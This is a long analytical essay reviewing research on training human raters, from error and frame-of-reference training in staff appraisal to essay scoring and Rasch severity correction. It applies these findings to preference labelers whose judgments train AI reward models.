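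For ranking the interviewers overall (differential elevation), Stamoulis reports only one difference, between frame-of-reference training and the control session. His target scores were the average ratings of 193 other students, so they may have included mistakes that students share. Despite these limits, the experiment makes it harder to credit the warning itself for the better correlation in Pulakos's study.

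The students trained on rating errors averaged 8.3 correct answers on a ten-question test about those errors, against 4.1 in the other two groups. A labeling company that quizzes its workers on common biases could see equally high scores without learning anything about the quality of their labels.

### Trading one habit for another

Bernardin and Pence argued that error training teaches a new response habit. A rater who used to give everyone similar, high marks learns to give lower, more varied ones without having to look more closely at the work. Stamoulis's trainers told raters to avoid halo by spreading their marks and to avoid leniency by lowering them. Raters could easily do both without watching the tape.

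The second practice tape in Pulakos's study shows how this can go wrong. The experts thought the manager was poor at everything, and scored him 2.8 for controlling the interview, 1.5 for rapport, 2.1 for resolving conflict, 2.7 for developing the subordinate and 2.3 for motivating him. A rater who gave him a 2 on every criterion would miss by about half a point on average. A rater who remembered that people are not all good or all bad might give 4, 1, 3, 2 and 5. She would miss by 1.2 points on average, but only the first rater's scores would look like halo on a flipchart.

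Expecting a bell curve can mislead raters in the same way. Employers try to hire good people and dismiss bad ones, so a rater who makes her ratings fit the curve may have to rate some good employees as mediocre.

Several students who had both kinds of training told Pulakos that they had deliberately spread out their marks to avoid the errors, even when they would have preferred to rate a manager more uniformly. She suggests that the group's lower correlation could also be due to having to take in twice as much information in the same time, and her design can't separate the two explanations.

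Error training does not always remove real patterns along with false ones. In Pulakos's study, the error-trained students' marks were correlated with one another about as strongly as the experts' were, so on average the students had not overcorrected. But their marks were not significantly closer to the targets than those of untrained students. They had learned roughly how much to vary their marks, but not which to raise and which to lower. This fits Murphy and Balzer's finding of a near-zero link between error patterns and accuracy.

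### Warnings about length, tone and format

Labeling guidelines give similar warnings, like the one about length, formatting and citations in the report-comparison project. Such warnings address a real problem. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that an assertive tone affected how many factual errors annotators perceived. However, the study used an earlier generation of models, and it doesn't show whether a warning would remove the bias.

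Suppose a labeler judges 100 pairs, and the longer answer is better in 65 of them, perhaps because it covers more of the question. She picks the longer answer 75 times, so at least 10 of her choices are wrong. Her supervisor warns her about length. In the next 100 pairs, the longer answer is again better in 65, but she picks it only 50 times, so at least 15 of her choices are wrong. If the supervisor measures length bias as the distance from an even split, her measured bias falls to zero even though her minimum number of errors has risen from 10 to 15.

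These are minimum error counts, so the warning could still have helped. Her total errors equal the gap between 65 and the number of times she chose the longer answer, plus two for each pair of opposite errors that cancel out. Before the warning, she might have wrongly chosen the longer answer 18 times and the shorter one 8 times, for 26 errors. If the warning made her read more carefully, those figures might have changed to 3 and 18, for 21 errors. But she could also have reached the same even split by picking the shorter answer whenever she was unsure, and made more errors than before.

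The labels also affect the reward model. If the model's only input were which answer was longer, correct labels would train it to score the longer answer about 0.62 points higher. The unwarned labeler's choices would increase that gap to 1.10 points, which encourages padding. The warned labeler's choices would eliminate the gap, so the model would give no credit for the extra material that made the longer answers better. A real reward model is given the full text and can learn some of the difference between substance and padding, but the labels it learns from sometimes penalise substance.

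Tone and formatting can also reflect real differences in quality. Numbered steps may make a repair easier to follow, and an answer may sound confident because it is right. If a guideline tells labelers to ignore these features, their choices should be checked to see whether they are also ignoring useful evidence. The benchmark should be how often the longer, more confident or better-formatted answer wins among gold pairs from the same kind of work. An even split is the right benchmark only when the two answers are otherwise equally good.

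### Would a specific warning work better?

A defender of warnings could reply that the old training was too vague. An instruction to "avoid halo" doesn't describe the work being rated, but a labeling guideline can show what the mistake looks like. A trainer might show one pair in which the longer answer makes the same point three times, and another in which only the longer answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction. Labelers would then learn when to discount length and when to reward the extra content.

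Pulakos's results offer some support for this. Accuracy training improved ratings on only three of the five criteria. After seeing the results, she suggested that training helped on these three because their descriptions were clearer. The description for one of them, developing the subordinate, defined a top performer as someone who sets up a specific development programme and suggests particular courses. Training did not improve accuracy on rapport, whose description relied on phrases such as "warm and supportive". If she is right, "check whether the second half adds a fact or a step" will help labelers more than "do not be swayed by length".

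Examples alone are not enough, though. Stamoulis's error training used six videotapes, each followed by a set of marks that showed halo or leniency. These examples illustrated bad rating but didn't teach trainees to recognise good interviewing. When a warning about length comes with pairs that show when the longer answer should be preferred, the pairs teach the standard itself, so any improvement may owe little to the warning.

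The experiments by Borman, Pulakos and Stamoulis all asked people to score performances on several criteria. A preference labeler who makes a single choice doesn't have several scores to spread apart, so the case against warning her rests on analogy. Researchers could test it directly by randomly assigning labelers to no warning, a general warning or a warning with examples, then giving all of them the same hidden gold pairs. In some pairs the longer answer should be better because it is more complete, and in others it should be worse because it is padded. Detecting a fall from 26 errors per 100 to 21 would take roughly 1,100 judgments in each group, and more if labelers differ much in ability. The researchers should count wrong choices of the longer answer separately from wrong choices of the shorter one, since a warning may reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

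## Frame-of-reference training

Frame-of-reference training shows raters what good and poor work look like and which score each deserves. Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 as an alternative to error training, which shows raters what faulty ratings look like. The accuracy training in Pulakos's experiment was an early version of frame-of-reference training. Researchers on staff appraisal now generally prefer it to other methods, though most of the evidence comes from students who watched videos of managers.

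### A 45-minute session

*Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology* (Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues, 2012) describes a typical session with students at an American university. The students were going to rate managers on analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and interpersonal sensitivity. The trainer read the definition of each criterion aloud while the students followed along on the rating form, then described what a manager might do at different levels of each one. Under leadership, for example, a good manager states the purpose of a meeting and asks for the employee's views.

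Next, the students watched a practice video and rated the manager in it. In this protocol the practice manager usually does well on some criteria and badly on others, so raters can't get the right scores from a single overall impression. The trainer wrote everyone's ratings on a blackboard, and the group discussed them. Finally, the trainer gave the target score for each criterion and explained why the manager deserved it. The whole session took about 45 minutes.

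A control group spent the same time with the same form and heard the same definitions, but then watched a general film about performance appraisal. Any advantage for the trained group must therefore come from the examples, the practice or the feedback.

Both groups then watched videos of two managers, each meeting with an employee, and rated the managers. One manager was fairly effective and the other less so. Three graduate students had set the target scores by rating the videos separately and then agreeing on a single set. Each student had 30 hours of training as an assessor and regularly did such assessments.

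### What raters are supposed to learn

Suppose two raters watch a manager cut short an employee's excuses and set a deadline. One raises the manager's rating for decisiveness, and the other lowers it for insensitivity. Both paid attention, but they interpret the behaviour differently, so a warning about halo or leniency would not make them agree. Frame-of-reference training tries to replace such private standards with a shared one, so that raters put the same behaviour under the same criterion and give it the same weight.

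Psychologists call a mental standard of this kind a schema. Gorman and Rentsch (2009), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy*, tested whether training changes raters' schemas. After the session, trained raters' schemas were closer to a reference schema than those of a control group, and raters with more accurate schemas also gave more accurate ratings. These results fit the theory but don't prove that a more accurate schema causes more accurate ratings, because quick or attentive raters might do better at both learning the schema and rating.

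### Which kinds of accuracy improve

*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of more than four times as many studies as Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review. Both reviews concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. Roch and colleagues also found that some kinds of accuracy improve more than others, with the largest apparent gains in Borman's correlation, which measures rank order, and in accuracy about what the person being rated did. That is encouraging for preference annotation, where the task is to rank responses correctly.

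The experiment by Hoffman and colleagues had a third group, which received no frame-of-reference training but used a form with examples of effective and ineffective behaviour printed under each criterion. Each group had about 50 students.

| Measure | Control | Training | Examples on the form | Gain from training | Gain from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the general level of scores (elevation) | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
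| Error in comparing the managers overall (differential elevation) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Error in comparing the criteria (stereotype accuracy) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Error on each manager's strengths and weaknesses (differential accuracy) | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Borman's correlation (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The last two columns give each gain in standard deviations, calculated from the published means and spreads. A gain of 0.5 means the average trained student did better than about 69% of the control group. Training had a significant effect on the general level of scores, the overall comparison of managers and Borman's correlation, but not on the other two measures.

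An ordinary correlation can't exceed 1, so the researchers presumably transformed the figures for Borman's correlation before averaging them to get 1.03. With only two managers, a correlation across people on one criterion could only be 1 or −1, so they probably computed it across criteria. The second row is the better guide for preference labels, and it shows a moderate gain.

The form with examples did about as well as the training. The only significant difference was in the general level of scores, where training did better, and that level matters little for preference labels. Two groups of 50 are too small to establish that the methods work equally well, but the result suggests that good examples provide much of the benefit of training. A labeling company could print them beside the two answers at almost no cost, and labelers would still see them weeks after a training session.

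### Most of the gain came from the poor manager

Researchers later pooled the data from four experiments that used this protocol and the same two videos, including those by Hoffman and colleagues and by Gorman and Rentsch. The 471 participants, students at three American universities, were randomly assigned to frame-of-reference training (302 students) or a control session (169). The pooled analysis estimated how much of the variation in their ratings came from each source.

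| Source of variation | Trained | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the good and the poor manager | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Students' individual reactions to each manager | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Differences between criteria for the same manager | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Remaining error | 25.9% | 39.3% |

Small effects, such as differences between universities, make up the rest. The quality of the manager explained more than the students' quirks and random error combined in the trained group, but less in the control group.

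These shares suggest that, if the errors follow a bell curve, roughly 96 in 100 trained students would give the better manager the higher average score, compared with about 86 in 100 controls. So untrained students could usually tell which manager was better, and training cut wrong rankings from about 14 in 100 to 4.

The two groups gave the good manager similar scores, but the control group rated the poor manager higher on five of the six scores, which covered five criteria and an overall rating. Experts had given the poor manager 2.7 out of 5 on four criteria, which the form described as "slightly weak", and 3.5 on sensitivity, which counted as "effective". Without training, students apparently rated a mediocre performance as decent.

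A student could widen the gap between the managers without rating more accurately. Giving the poor manager the lowest mark for everything, for example, would also increase the first share in the table. Some evidence suggests that the trained students judged each manager too much as a whole. In the experts' scores, the variance between criteria for the same manager was about a fifth of the variance between managers, compared with about an eighteenth in the trained students' ratings. The trained students had become good at telling the better manager from the worse one, but were much less good at seeing what each did well. That would be a serious problem for feedback to the managers, but a smaller one for a preference label.

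The design also limits what we can conclude about poor performance in general. There was one poor manager and one good one, so the training may have helped with something else about the poor manager, such as his manner or the employee he was talking to. Most of the students had never rated anyone's work. They rated the videos straight after the session, with the trainer's examples fresh in their minds. The control group had no practice video, so part of the trained group's advantage may have come from having used the form once.

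Two other small studies suggest that practice doesn't explain the whole gain. Participants, 58 students in one study and 45 people from the general workforce in the other, rated performances twice before the training and once after it. The first two rounds showed how much people improve through repetition alone, and the training added to that improvement.

### Practice, delay and memory

The training may make raters worse at remembering specific behavior. A rater who has learned to classify what she sees as "weak on sensitivity" may later remember the category and forget what the manager said. Her rating could still be right, but she would find it harder to justify, and she might falsely remember the manager doing things that weak managers typically do.

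In *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback on the Accuracy*, Cesare and Dickinson (1995) randomly assigned 99 students to frame-of-reference training, a control session or a third method in which the trainer also thought aloud while judging a video. Within each group, each student rated zero, one or three practice videos. The next day, all the students briefly reviewed the criteria and rated seven managers on a five-point scale.

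Control students scored managers an average of 0.43 points above the targets, compared with 0.18 points for those with frame-of-reference training. Thinking aloud gave almost the same result (0.20). So the benefit lasted overnight, at least with a reminder. But the training took three and a half hours before any extra practice, much longer than Hoffman's, and still accounted for less than 1% of the total variance in the ratings.

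The students also ticked off on a checklist what each manager had done. Cesare and Dickinson scored these checklists with d′, which measures how well people distinguish things that happened from things that didn't. A score of zero means guessing. The frame-of-reference group scored 1.18 and the control group 1.17, so the trained students judged better but remembered the managers' behaviour about as well as the control group did. Only the students whose trainer had thought aloud did better on the checklist, with a d′ of 1.37. The frame-of-reference group's result does not fit well with the review by Roch and colleagues, in which accuracy about behaviour was among the things that improved most. The review deserves more weight because it covers many experiments.

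Students who rated three practice videos were no closer to the target scores than students who rated none. However, some of those who practised were in the control group, which never saw the target scores and so got no feedback, and even the students who rated no practice videos had watched a demonstration tape. Still, the result fits Hoffman's finding that examples on a form can help nearly as much as a full training session. A company with an hour for training should probably choose better examples before it adds more practice items.

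Labelers can scroll back, so they depend less on memory than people who watch a video. But someone comparing two 3,000-word reports will not reread every paragraph before choosing, so it is worth checking any reason she gives for her choice against the text.

### Evidence from people at work

There is much less evidence from working raters. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) compared several kinds of training among 85 students and 42 employees. Ratings of task performance came closest to the experts' after a programme that combined frame-of-reference training with instruction on the performance criteria, rating errors and how to observe behaviour. Frame-of-reference training alone did not stand out. For ratings of "citizenship", such as helping colleagues beyond one's formal duties, the combined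 programme helped the employees, but no programme helped the students. The combined programme's advantage conflicts with Pulakos's finding that adding error training to accuracy training brought no benefit, but 42 employees spread over several groups are too few to settle the question.

Hoffman and colleagues also tried their form, which included examples, outside the laboratory, in an executive MBA course for which subordinates rated 321 managers and other professionals. The subordinates used the old form for those who enrolled in 2004 and 2005 and the new form for those who enrolled from 2006 to 2008. Ratings on the new form distinguished better between criteria and contained less random error. But the groups came from different years, the form changed in other ways too, and nobody had target scores for the managers' real work, so the field results can't show that the ratings became more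 accurate.

The real-world evidence is thin partly because frame-of-reference training needs target scores, which are easy to set for a video that experts can replay but very hard to set for a year of someone's work. Preference annotation is closer to the laboratory studies in this respect, because the AI responses are fixed, experts can study them for as long as they like, and labelers see exactly what the experts saw.

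### Experiments on judging AI output

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people who label language-model answers to frame-of-reference training or a control session. Developers still use parts of the method. *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes a compulsory calibration phase. Only annotators who agreed closely enough with expert labels could go on to real work. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to tell whether the calibration improved anyone's judgment or only removed people who disagreed with the experts. In the closest controlled experiments, researchers taught people to judge something else about AI systems.

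Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked crowdworkers to tell human writing from text by GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Untrained workers were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Three other groups received a short training first. Workers who read instructions about what to look for were right 52% of the time. Those who judged three practice texts, and saw the right answer and an explanation after each, were right 55% of the time. Those who did the same with pairs of texts, one human and one by the model, were right 53% of the time.

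Only the practice texts made a significant difference overall, and even they had no significant effect within any one type of writing (stories, news or recipes). They did lead workers to focus more on content, which was a more sensible basis for judgment. In a sample of the workers' explanations, comments about content rose from 25% to 50% of the total, while comments about spelling, style and the like fell from 47% to 33%. But the workers' answers didn't become much more accurate, and agreement between workers stayed close to the level expected by chance.

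This was a very hard task, and the training took only minutes. The untrained workers had also taken part in an earlier round, so the comparison with them was not fully randomised. GPT-3 is now several generations old, and spotting a machine's writing is a different skill from judging whether an answer is good. Even so, preference labelers may also start giving better reasons before they make better choices, and a trainer who reads only the reasons could easily be too optimistic.

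Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, came closer to frame-of-reference training. They taught people one of two rules for choosing between two paths in a simple computer game, where a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Some people learned to prefer the path with more points so far (partial return), while others learned to prefer the path that departed less from the best possible play (regret).

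The two rules can disagree. Suppose one path makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. Another makes three moves straight towards the goal and collects nothing, for a total of −3. The first path has more points so far, but it ends six squares further from the goal. If both vehicles then drive straight there, the first finishes four points behind, which makes the second path better on regret.

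Training covered how to calculate the rule, a worked example and practice with feedback. Each group, including a control group, had ten people, and each person then judged 50 pairs of paths. Both kinds of training brought people's choices significantly closer to the rule they were taught. Each trained group also saw a question worded to suit its rule, so the wording may account for part of the effect. In a separate test, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the wording of the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards points so far, while a question about better decision-making had no significant effect.

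The researchers then taught new groups the rules in the same game but tested them in a different one, with a spaceship and different rewards. People trained on points so far still followed that rule more closely than the control group did. People trained on regret did not follow theirs more closely, perhaps because the calculation had tired them out. They reported more trouble concentrating. The control group was also already fairly close to the regret rule. This is a concern for any training that uses one kind of task to prepare labelers for many others, because people may not carry over a standard that takes a lot of effort to apply.

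Following the rule more closely did not always produce better training data. In the original game, people trained to judge by the points earned so far followed that rule well, but a reward function learned from their choices guided the vehicle worse than one learned from the control group's choices. In the new game, people trained to judge by regret did not follow their rule any better, yet their choices produced better reward functions than the control group's. A developer should therefore check the model trained on the labels as well as the labelers' scores on practice items. These results are only suggestive for language models, because the groups were small and the correct answers in the game can be calculated.

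Examples can also change labelers' choices by changing what they expect of the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but dangerous for a clumsy one. A labeler who thinks the car drives well may prefer the cliff road and so train a clumsy car to take it.

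To test whether such beliefs matter, they showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then viewed pairs of clips and chose between faster and more cautious driving. People who had seen the crashes favored caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be more cautious about 65 times in 100. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis included only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident about.

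Trainers should be careful with memorable failures, because labelers may become too suspicious of bold or detailed answers if the practice pairs contain far more dangerous mistakes than the real work does. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labelers a representative sample of the current model's outputs.

### A session for labelers

A frame-of-reference session for preference labelers could follow the order of the appraisal version, with pairs of answers instead of videos.

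1. The trainer reads the criteria aloud, for example correctness, usefulness, completeness and clarity, and says which comes first when they conflict.
2. For each criterion, she shows short extracts from a strong, a middling and a weak answer, and points to the words that put each extract at its level. The same extracts stay on the labeling page afterwards.
3. She works through one pair while thinking aloud, so that the labelers hear what she checks and in what order.
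4. The labelers judge a practice pair alone, and write down their choice and the sentence that decided it.
5. She puts all the choices and reasons on a screen, and the group discusses them.
6. She gives the target choice, explains it, and says what would have to change for the other answer to win.

Here is an invented practice pair. The user has cooked too much rice and asks whether she can freeze it, and how.

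| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Length and form | About 200 words, with headings | Four sentences |
| Cooling | Leave the pot on the counter overnight so that the rice cools completely | Spread the rice on a tray so that it cools within an hour |
| Freezing | Freeze in flat, labelled bags, one portion in each | Freeze in portions straight away |
| Reheating | Three methods, plus a tip for fried rice | Reheat once, until steaming hot all through |

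The target choice is B. Bacteria can grow in cooked rice left at room temperature overnight, and some produce a toxin that reheating doesn't destroy. Under the guideline, correctness comes first, and a mistake that could make the user ill outweighs any number of useful tips.

Suppose five of eight labelers pick A. Three say it is more complete, which is true. The trainer can agree and then show them the sentence about the counter. The other two say they noticed that sentence but thought it was a minor slip. They read carefully enough but gave the mistake too little weight, so they need the order of priorities explained again.

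The three who picked B also need attention. One of them wrote that B was "shorter and easier to read". Her choice matches the target, but the same reason would make her choose wrongly whenever the longer answer is better. This problem is more serious for pairs than for scores because a labeler who guesses will match the target half the time. With a single practice pair, a trainer can catch it only by reading the written reasons, and labelers should write them before they see anyone else's choice.

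In the next practice pair, the longer answer should be the better one, so that labelers don't conclude that short answers are the safer choice. The practice set should resemble the real work in subject and difficulty, because six pairs about cooking would not prepare labelers well for judging computer code.

### When both answers are strong

The trainer can make the rice example harder by correcting the mistake in A. Now both answers are safe and tell the user to cool the rice quickly. A offers more ways to reheat it, and B takes ten seconds to read. Knowing what a bad answer looks like no longer helps the labeler choose, because neither answer is bad.

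In the pooled experiments, training made almost no difference to the ratings of the good manager, which gives little reason to expect much improvement on pairs like this. The untrained students may have already judged him well, leaving no room for improvement. But nobody asked them to choose between two good managers, which is harder than recognising one, so we don't know whether training would have helped them choose.

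A developer can estimate how much training would improve labelers' overall accuracy. Suppose that in 30 of every 100 pairs, one answer has a serious flaw, and that in the other 70 both answers are sound but experts still agree on which is better. Untrained labelers choose correctly in 80% of the flawed pairs and 60% of the sound ones, for a total of 66 correct choices. If training raises accuracy on the flawed pairs to 90% and doesn't change it on the sound ones, the total rises to 69. If better models reduce the number of flawed pairs to 10 in every 100, the same training adds only one correct choice. Accuracy on a test made up entirely of flawed pairs would still rise by ten percentage points.

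Flaws in strong answers can also be small and hard to spot, like one wrong dose in an otherwise excellent page of medical advice. The poor manager in the experiments was only slightly weak on most criteria, and untrained students rated him too generously. Labelers may be too generous to a polished answer with one bad paragraph for a similar reason, and showing them examples of such paragraphs could help. This is a guess, but hidden gold pairs could test it.

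The pooled analysis of the four experiments suggested giving raters more practice with poor performances, because that was where training had helped. Labelers who mostly compare two competent answers instead need practice with close pairs, and examples that show why one good answer is better than another. They also need to know how closely the experts agreed. If seven of ten experts preferred the longer rice answer once its mistake was removed, the trainer should tell the labelers so and explain why the other three preferred the short one.

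## What training does for essay scorers, and what it leaves

Training for essay scorers closely resembles frame-of-reference training, and researchers have studied it among scorers of real tests. They usually found that training made each scorer's own scoring more consistent. It could also narrow the differences in severity between scorers, but some remained clearly harsher than others.

### Self-consistent but not interchangeable

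Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, studied 16 scorers of an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles, eight of them new and eight experienced. Before and after training, they scored overlapping sets from a pool of 60 essays for content, rhetorical control and language. She used a many-facet Rasch model to estimate how severe and consistent each scorer was.

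Severity and consistency are easy to confuse. A scorer who gives every essay a point less than her colleagues do is severe but consistent, and anyone who knows this can allow for it. A scorer who is a point low on some essays and a point high on just as many has average severity but is inconsistent, so nobody can predict whether her next score will be too low or too high.

Before training, the new scorers tended to be harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Afterwards, the two groups were more alike and most scorers were more consistent, but they still differed significantly in severity. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* quotes Weigle's 1994 statement that training "cannot make raters into duplicates of each other".

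The study had no group that scored twice without training, so some of the gain in consistency may have come from practice. Chance could also explain part of the convergence, because people with extreme results on a first measurement tend to get less extreme ones on a second. The study is therefore stronger evidence that scorers still differ in severity after training than that training made them consistent.

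Other researchers have found much the same. Eckes cites Lumley and McNamara (1995) among several studies in which marked differences in severity remained after training. According to Skar and Jølle's *Teachers as Raters* (2017), Elder and colleagues (2007) reported results similar to Weigle's when they evaluated an online training programme. Experience doesn't seem to remove the differences between scorers either. Davis (2014) notes earlier reports that essay scorers become more consistent with themselves over time, but not necessarily with one another. But Skar and Jølle also mention a 2004 study by Brown, Glasswell and Harland which suggests that training can make scoring more reliable.

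Skar and Jølle's own study tested whether much longer training would help. Norway had dropped a national writing test in 2006 because teachers' ratings were too unreliable. It introduced a new test in 2010 and set up a permanent panel of teachers to rate it. The panel attended seven workshops of two or three days in the first two years, and two a year after that. At each workshop, the teachers heard lectures on the criteria and the benchmark texts (example texts with official scores), then rated pupils' work in pairs, with a new partner each time.

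In 2015, eight panel members with two to five years of service independently rated the same 50 texts on six criteria. The reliability of a single member's ratings was 0.61, below the usual minimum of 0.70. It had been 0.46 in the panel's first year, but that figure came from different raters and texts, so the rise may not be due to training.

The estimated severities ran from −0.60 to 0.34 logits, or about half a point on the five-point scale. The most lenient member gave a 4 or a 5 in 37% of her ratings, and the harshest in 15% of his. These two had spent four and five years on the panel, so neither was new to the standard. Skar and Jølle could statistically separate the eight members into more than five levels of severity. Each member had given 300 ratings, which is enough data to reveal quite small differences, so that many levels does not mean the members were far apart.

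Interviews with seven of the eight panel members suggest one reason the differences lasted. One member said he did not always follow the benchmark texts, which were sometimes more lenient than he was. Another liked to rate a benchmark text before looking at its official score, and her score sometimes differed by two points. None of the seven mentioned consistency when explaining why they had joined the panel. These teachers knew the official standard, but at least two sometimes preferred their own, so explaining the official one again would probably not have changed their minds.

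### Training alone or in a group

Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, reports that Cushing Weigle's scorers had studied essays already scored by experts and then discussed the difficult ones together. Group sessions cost more because everyone has to attend at the same time, so several researchers have asked whether scorers learn as much alone.

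Knoch, Read and von Randow (2007), in *Re-training writing raters online*, compared online training with face-to-face training for scorers of a university's English test. Raczynski reports that each group had eight scorers, without random assignment, and that everyone scored a set of 70 essays before and after training. Both kinds of training brought the scorers closer together in severity, and the online version may have done so slightly better. Both groups had been consistent from the start. This is nearly the reverse of Weigle's result, possibly because these people already scored the test and had little inconsistency left to reduce. Given both results, the claim that training improves consistency but does nothing for severity is too simple.

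Raczynski ran a stronger experiment on a practice writing test for tenth-graders in Georgia. The 66 scorers had all worked on at least one earlier high-school scoring project. He randomly assigned them to train alone or in a group, and four dropped out. Everyone used the same materials. For each of four criteria, scorers read the rubric, studied 18 benchmark essays with notes explaining their scores, and scored ten practice essays. Scorers in the group condition discussed the essays with a trainer and their colleagues, while those who trained alone had only two individual meetings with a trainer.

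All the scorers then rated the same 50 essays from 1 to 5. Raczynski counted how often their scores exactly matched the experts'. The percentages below are converted from his log-odds estimates.

| Criterion | Trained alone | Trained in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 71% | 71% |
| Organization | 76% | 76% |
| Style | 73% | 74% |
| Conventions (grammar, usage and mechanics) | 71% | 75% |

Only the difference for conventions was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.05). Four separate tests would produce at least one such result by chance nearly one time in five. For ideas, a difference of much more than four percentage points in either direction is unlikely given the margin of error, though that margin ignores any differences between the six classes in which the scorers trained.

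Contrary to Raczynski's expectation, discussion did not help most with difficult essays, meaning those on which the four experts had not all given the same score. When scoring organization, the group-trained scorers matched the experts on 83% of the clear essays but on only 66% of those where the experts were a point apart. Scorers who trained alone matched them on 80% and 69%. A lively discussion may have left people with firm rules that worked less well on borderline essays, but the experiment can't show this.

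The experiment also had no untrained group, so it compared two ways of training but could not show how much either one helped. Real scoring would have been harder than the test, because Raczynski left out every essay on which the experts split evenly.

Two other studies also give little support to group training. In a study by Wolfe and McVay (2010), which Raczynski summarises, scorers who trained online were more accurate than those who trained in a group, though again they were not randomly assigned. Stafford and Cousins (2023), in *Improving Reliability in Assessing Integrative Learning Using Rubrics*, trained 12 university teachers to score students' electronic portfolios, six individually and six in a group. Those trained in a group did not agree with one another more than those trained individually, but they felt more confident about their scores. The sample is too small to prove much,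 but a labeling company should be wary of judging its training by how confident people feel afterwards.

Labelers who work from home may get most of the benefit of a live training session from well-chosen examples with written explanations, as long as someone is available to answer questions.

### Why large scoring pools may look better

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite a 2019 study by Nieto and Casabianca for the claim that big testing companies see few large rater effects. This seems to conflict with the Norwegian results, but both could be true.

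One reason is that an effect can be statistically clear without being large. A half-point gap between the harshest and most lenient of eight Norwegian teachers might not count as large in a company's report. Testing companies also dismiss scorers who keep missing the targets, so the most unusual ones don't stay long.

One harsh scorer barely changes the average of a large pool, but she can still affect individual candidates. If two people read each essay and the programme averages their scores, a scorer who is a full point too harsh lowers the score of every candidate she reads by half a point. Those candidates have grounds for complaint even if the company can truthfully report that rater effects are negligible overall.

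Raczynski's results fit the more optimistic picture. More than 99% of the scores were within a point of the experts', and on average the scorers were neither harsher nor more lenient than the experts. Their accuracy in scoring ideas varied somewhat, and his estimates imply that about 95% of such scorers would match the experts between 62% and 78% of the time. For organization, he found no significant differences between scorers. The scorers had done this work before and were judging answers to a single prompt, with benchmarks chosen for it. Labelers who are new to the work and judge answers to thousands of different requests have none of these conditions, and nobody has shown which of them matters most.

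### Rewriting the rubric instead

Sometimes the rubric causes the disagreement. The Center for Assessment gives the example of a rubric reworded to ask for a required concept and two supporting details. That example and the gain in agreement of up to 30% both come from a report by Leacock, Gonzalez and Conarroe (2014). A new rubric also takes less work than retraining because someone has to write it only once, and it helps scorers who join later.

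The figure needs some caution because it describes the best case, and the Center does not specify whether it means 30% or 30 percentage points. If agreement started at 60%, a 30% increase would bring it to 78%, while a 30-point increase would bring it to 90%. The report was about short answers that computers would score, and short answers are easier than essays to reduce to a list of required contents. No one compared the rewording with extra training for the same scorers.

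A stricter rubric can also raise agreement by changing what counts as a good answer. Suppose pupils have to explain why a ship's captain turned back. One pupil names the storm and copies two sentences about the weather. Another explains how the storm threatened the ship's damaged mast, but mentions only that detail. Scorers using a rubric based on the number of details will agree that the first answer deserves the higher score, but many teachers would think them wrong. The Center warns that a revised rubric must still reflect the purpose and rigour of the question.

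Training can't make labelers agree on a score that has no clear meaning, and the rubric for the summaries that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed left several scores undefined. Its seven-point scale for coherence defined only a 1, a 4 and a 7. A 4 meant mistakes or confusing phrasing that made the summary "a bit hard to understand", and a 7 meant that it was "perfectly clear". Labelers had to decide what deserved a 5 or a 6. The accuracy scale also defined a 5, as the highest score for a summary that included anything the original did not mention. But a summary with no incorrect or misleading statements earned a 7, so a labeler who followed the rubric literally had almost no reason to give a 6.

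### Subtracting a scorer's severity

If training leaves stable differences in severity, a testing programme can correct for them afterwards. McNamara (1996), whom Eckes quotes, thought training should aim to make raters internally consistent, and that programmes should accept the remaining stable differences as "a fact of life" and compensate for them. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* similarly describes the statistical model as treating each rater as an independent expert rather than a "scoring machine".

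Eckes applied the correction to real candidates' scores on a test of German for people applying to German universities. Two licensed raters scored each essay. He analysed all 29 raters together and calculated a "fair score" for each candidate, which is the score the model predicts a rater of average severity would give.

One candidate averaged 4.33, just below the 4.50 needed for the top level. One of her two raters was the harshest of the 29, and the other was slightly harsher than average. Her fair score of 4.65 would have put her in the top level. Another candidate averaged 4.50 from two very lenient raters, and his fair score of 4.03 would have put him a level lower. In all, the correction would have changed the writing level of 183 candidates (13.5%), moving 140 down and 43 up.

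The raters had passed a strict selection and gone through extensive training, yet the harshest and most lenient differed by 4.26 logits. Neighbouring levels on this test begin about 3.5 to 3.9 logits apart, so the difference is a little more than one full level on a four-level scale.

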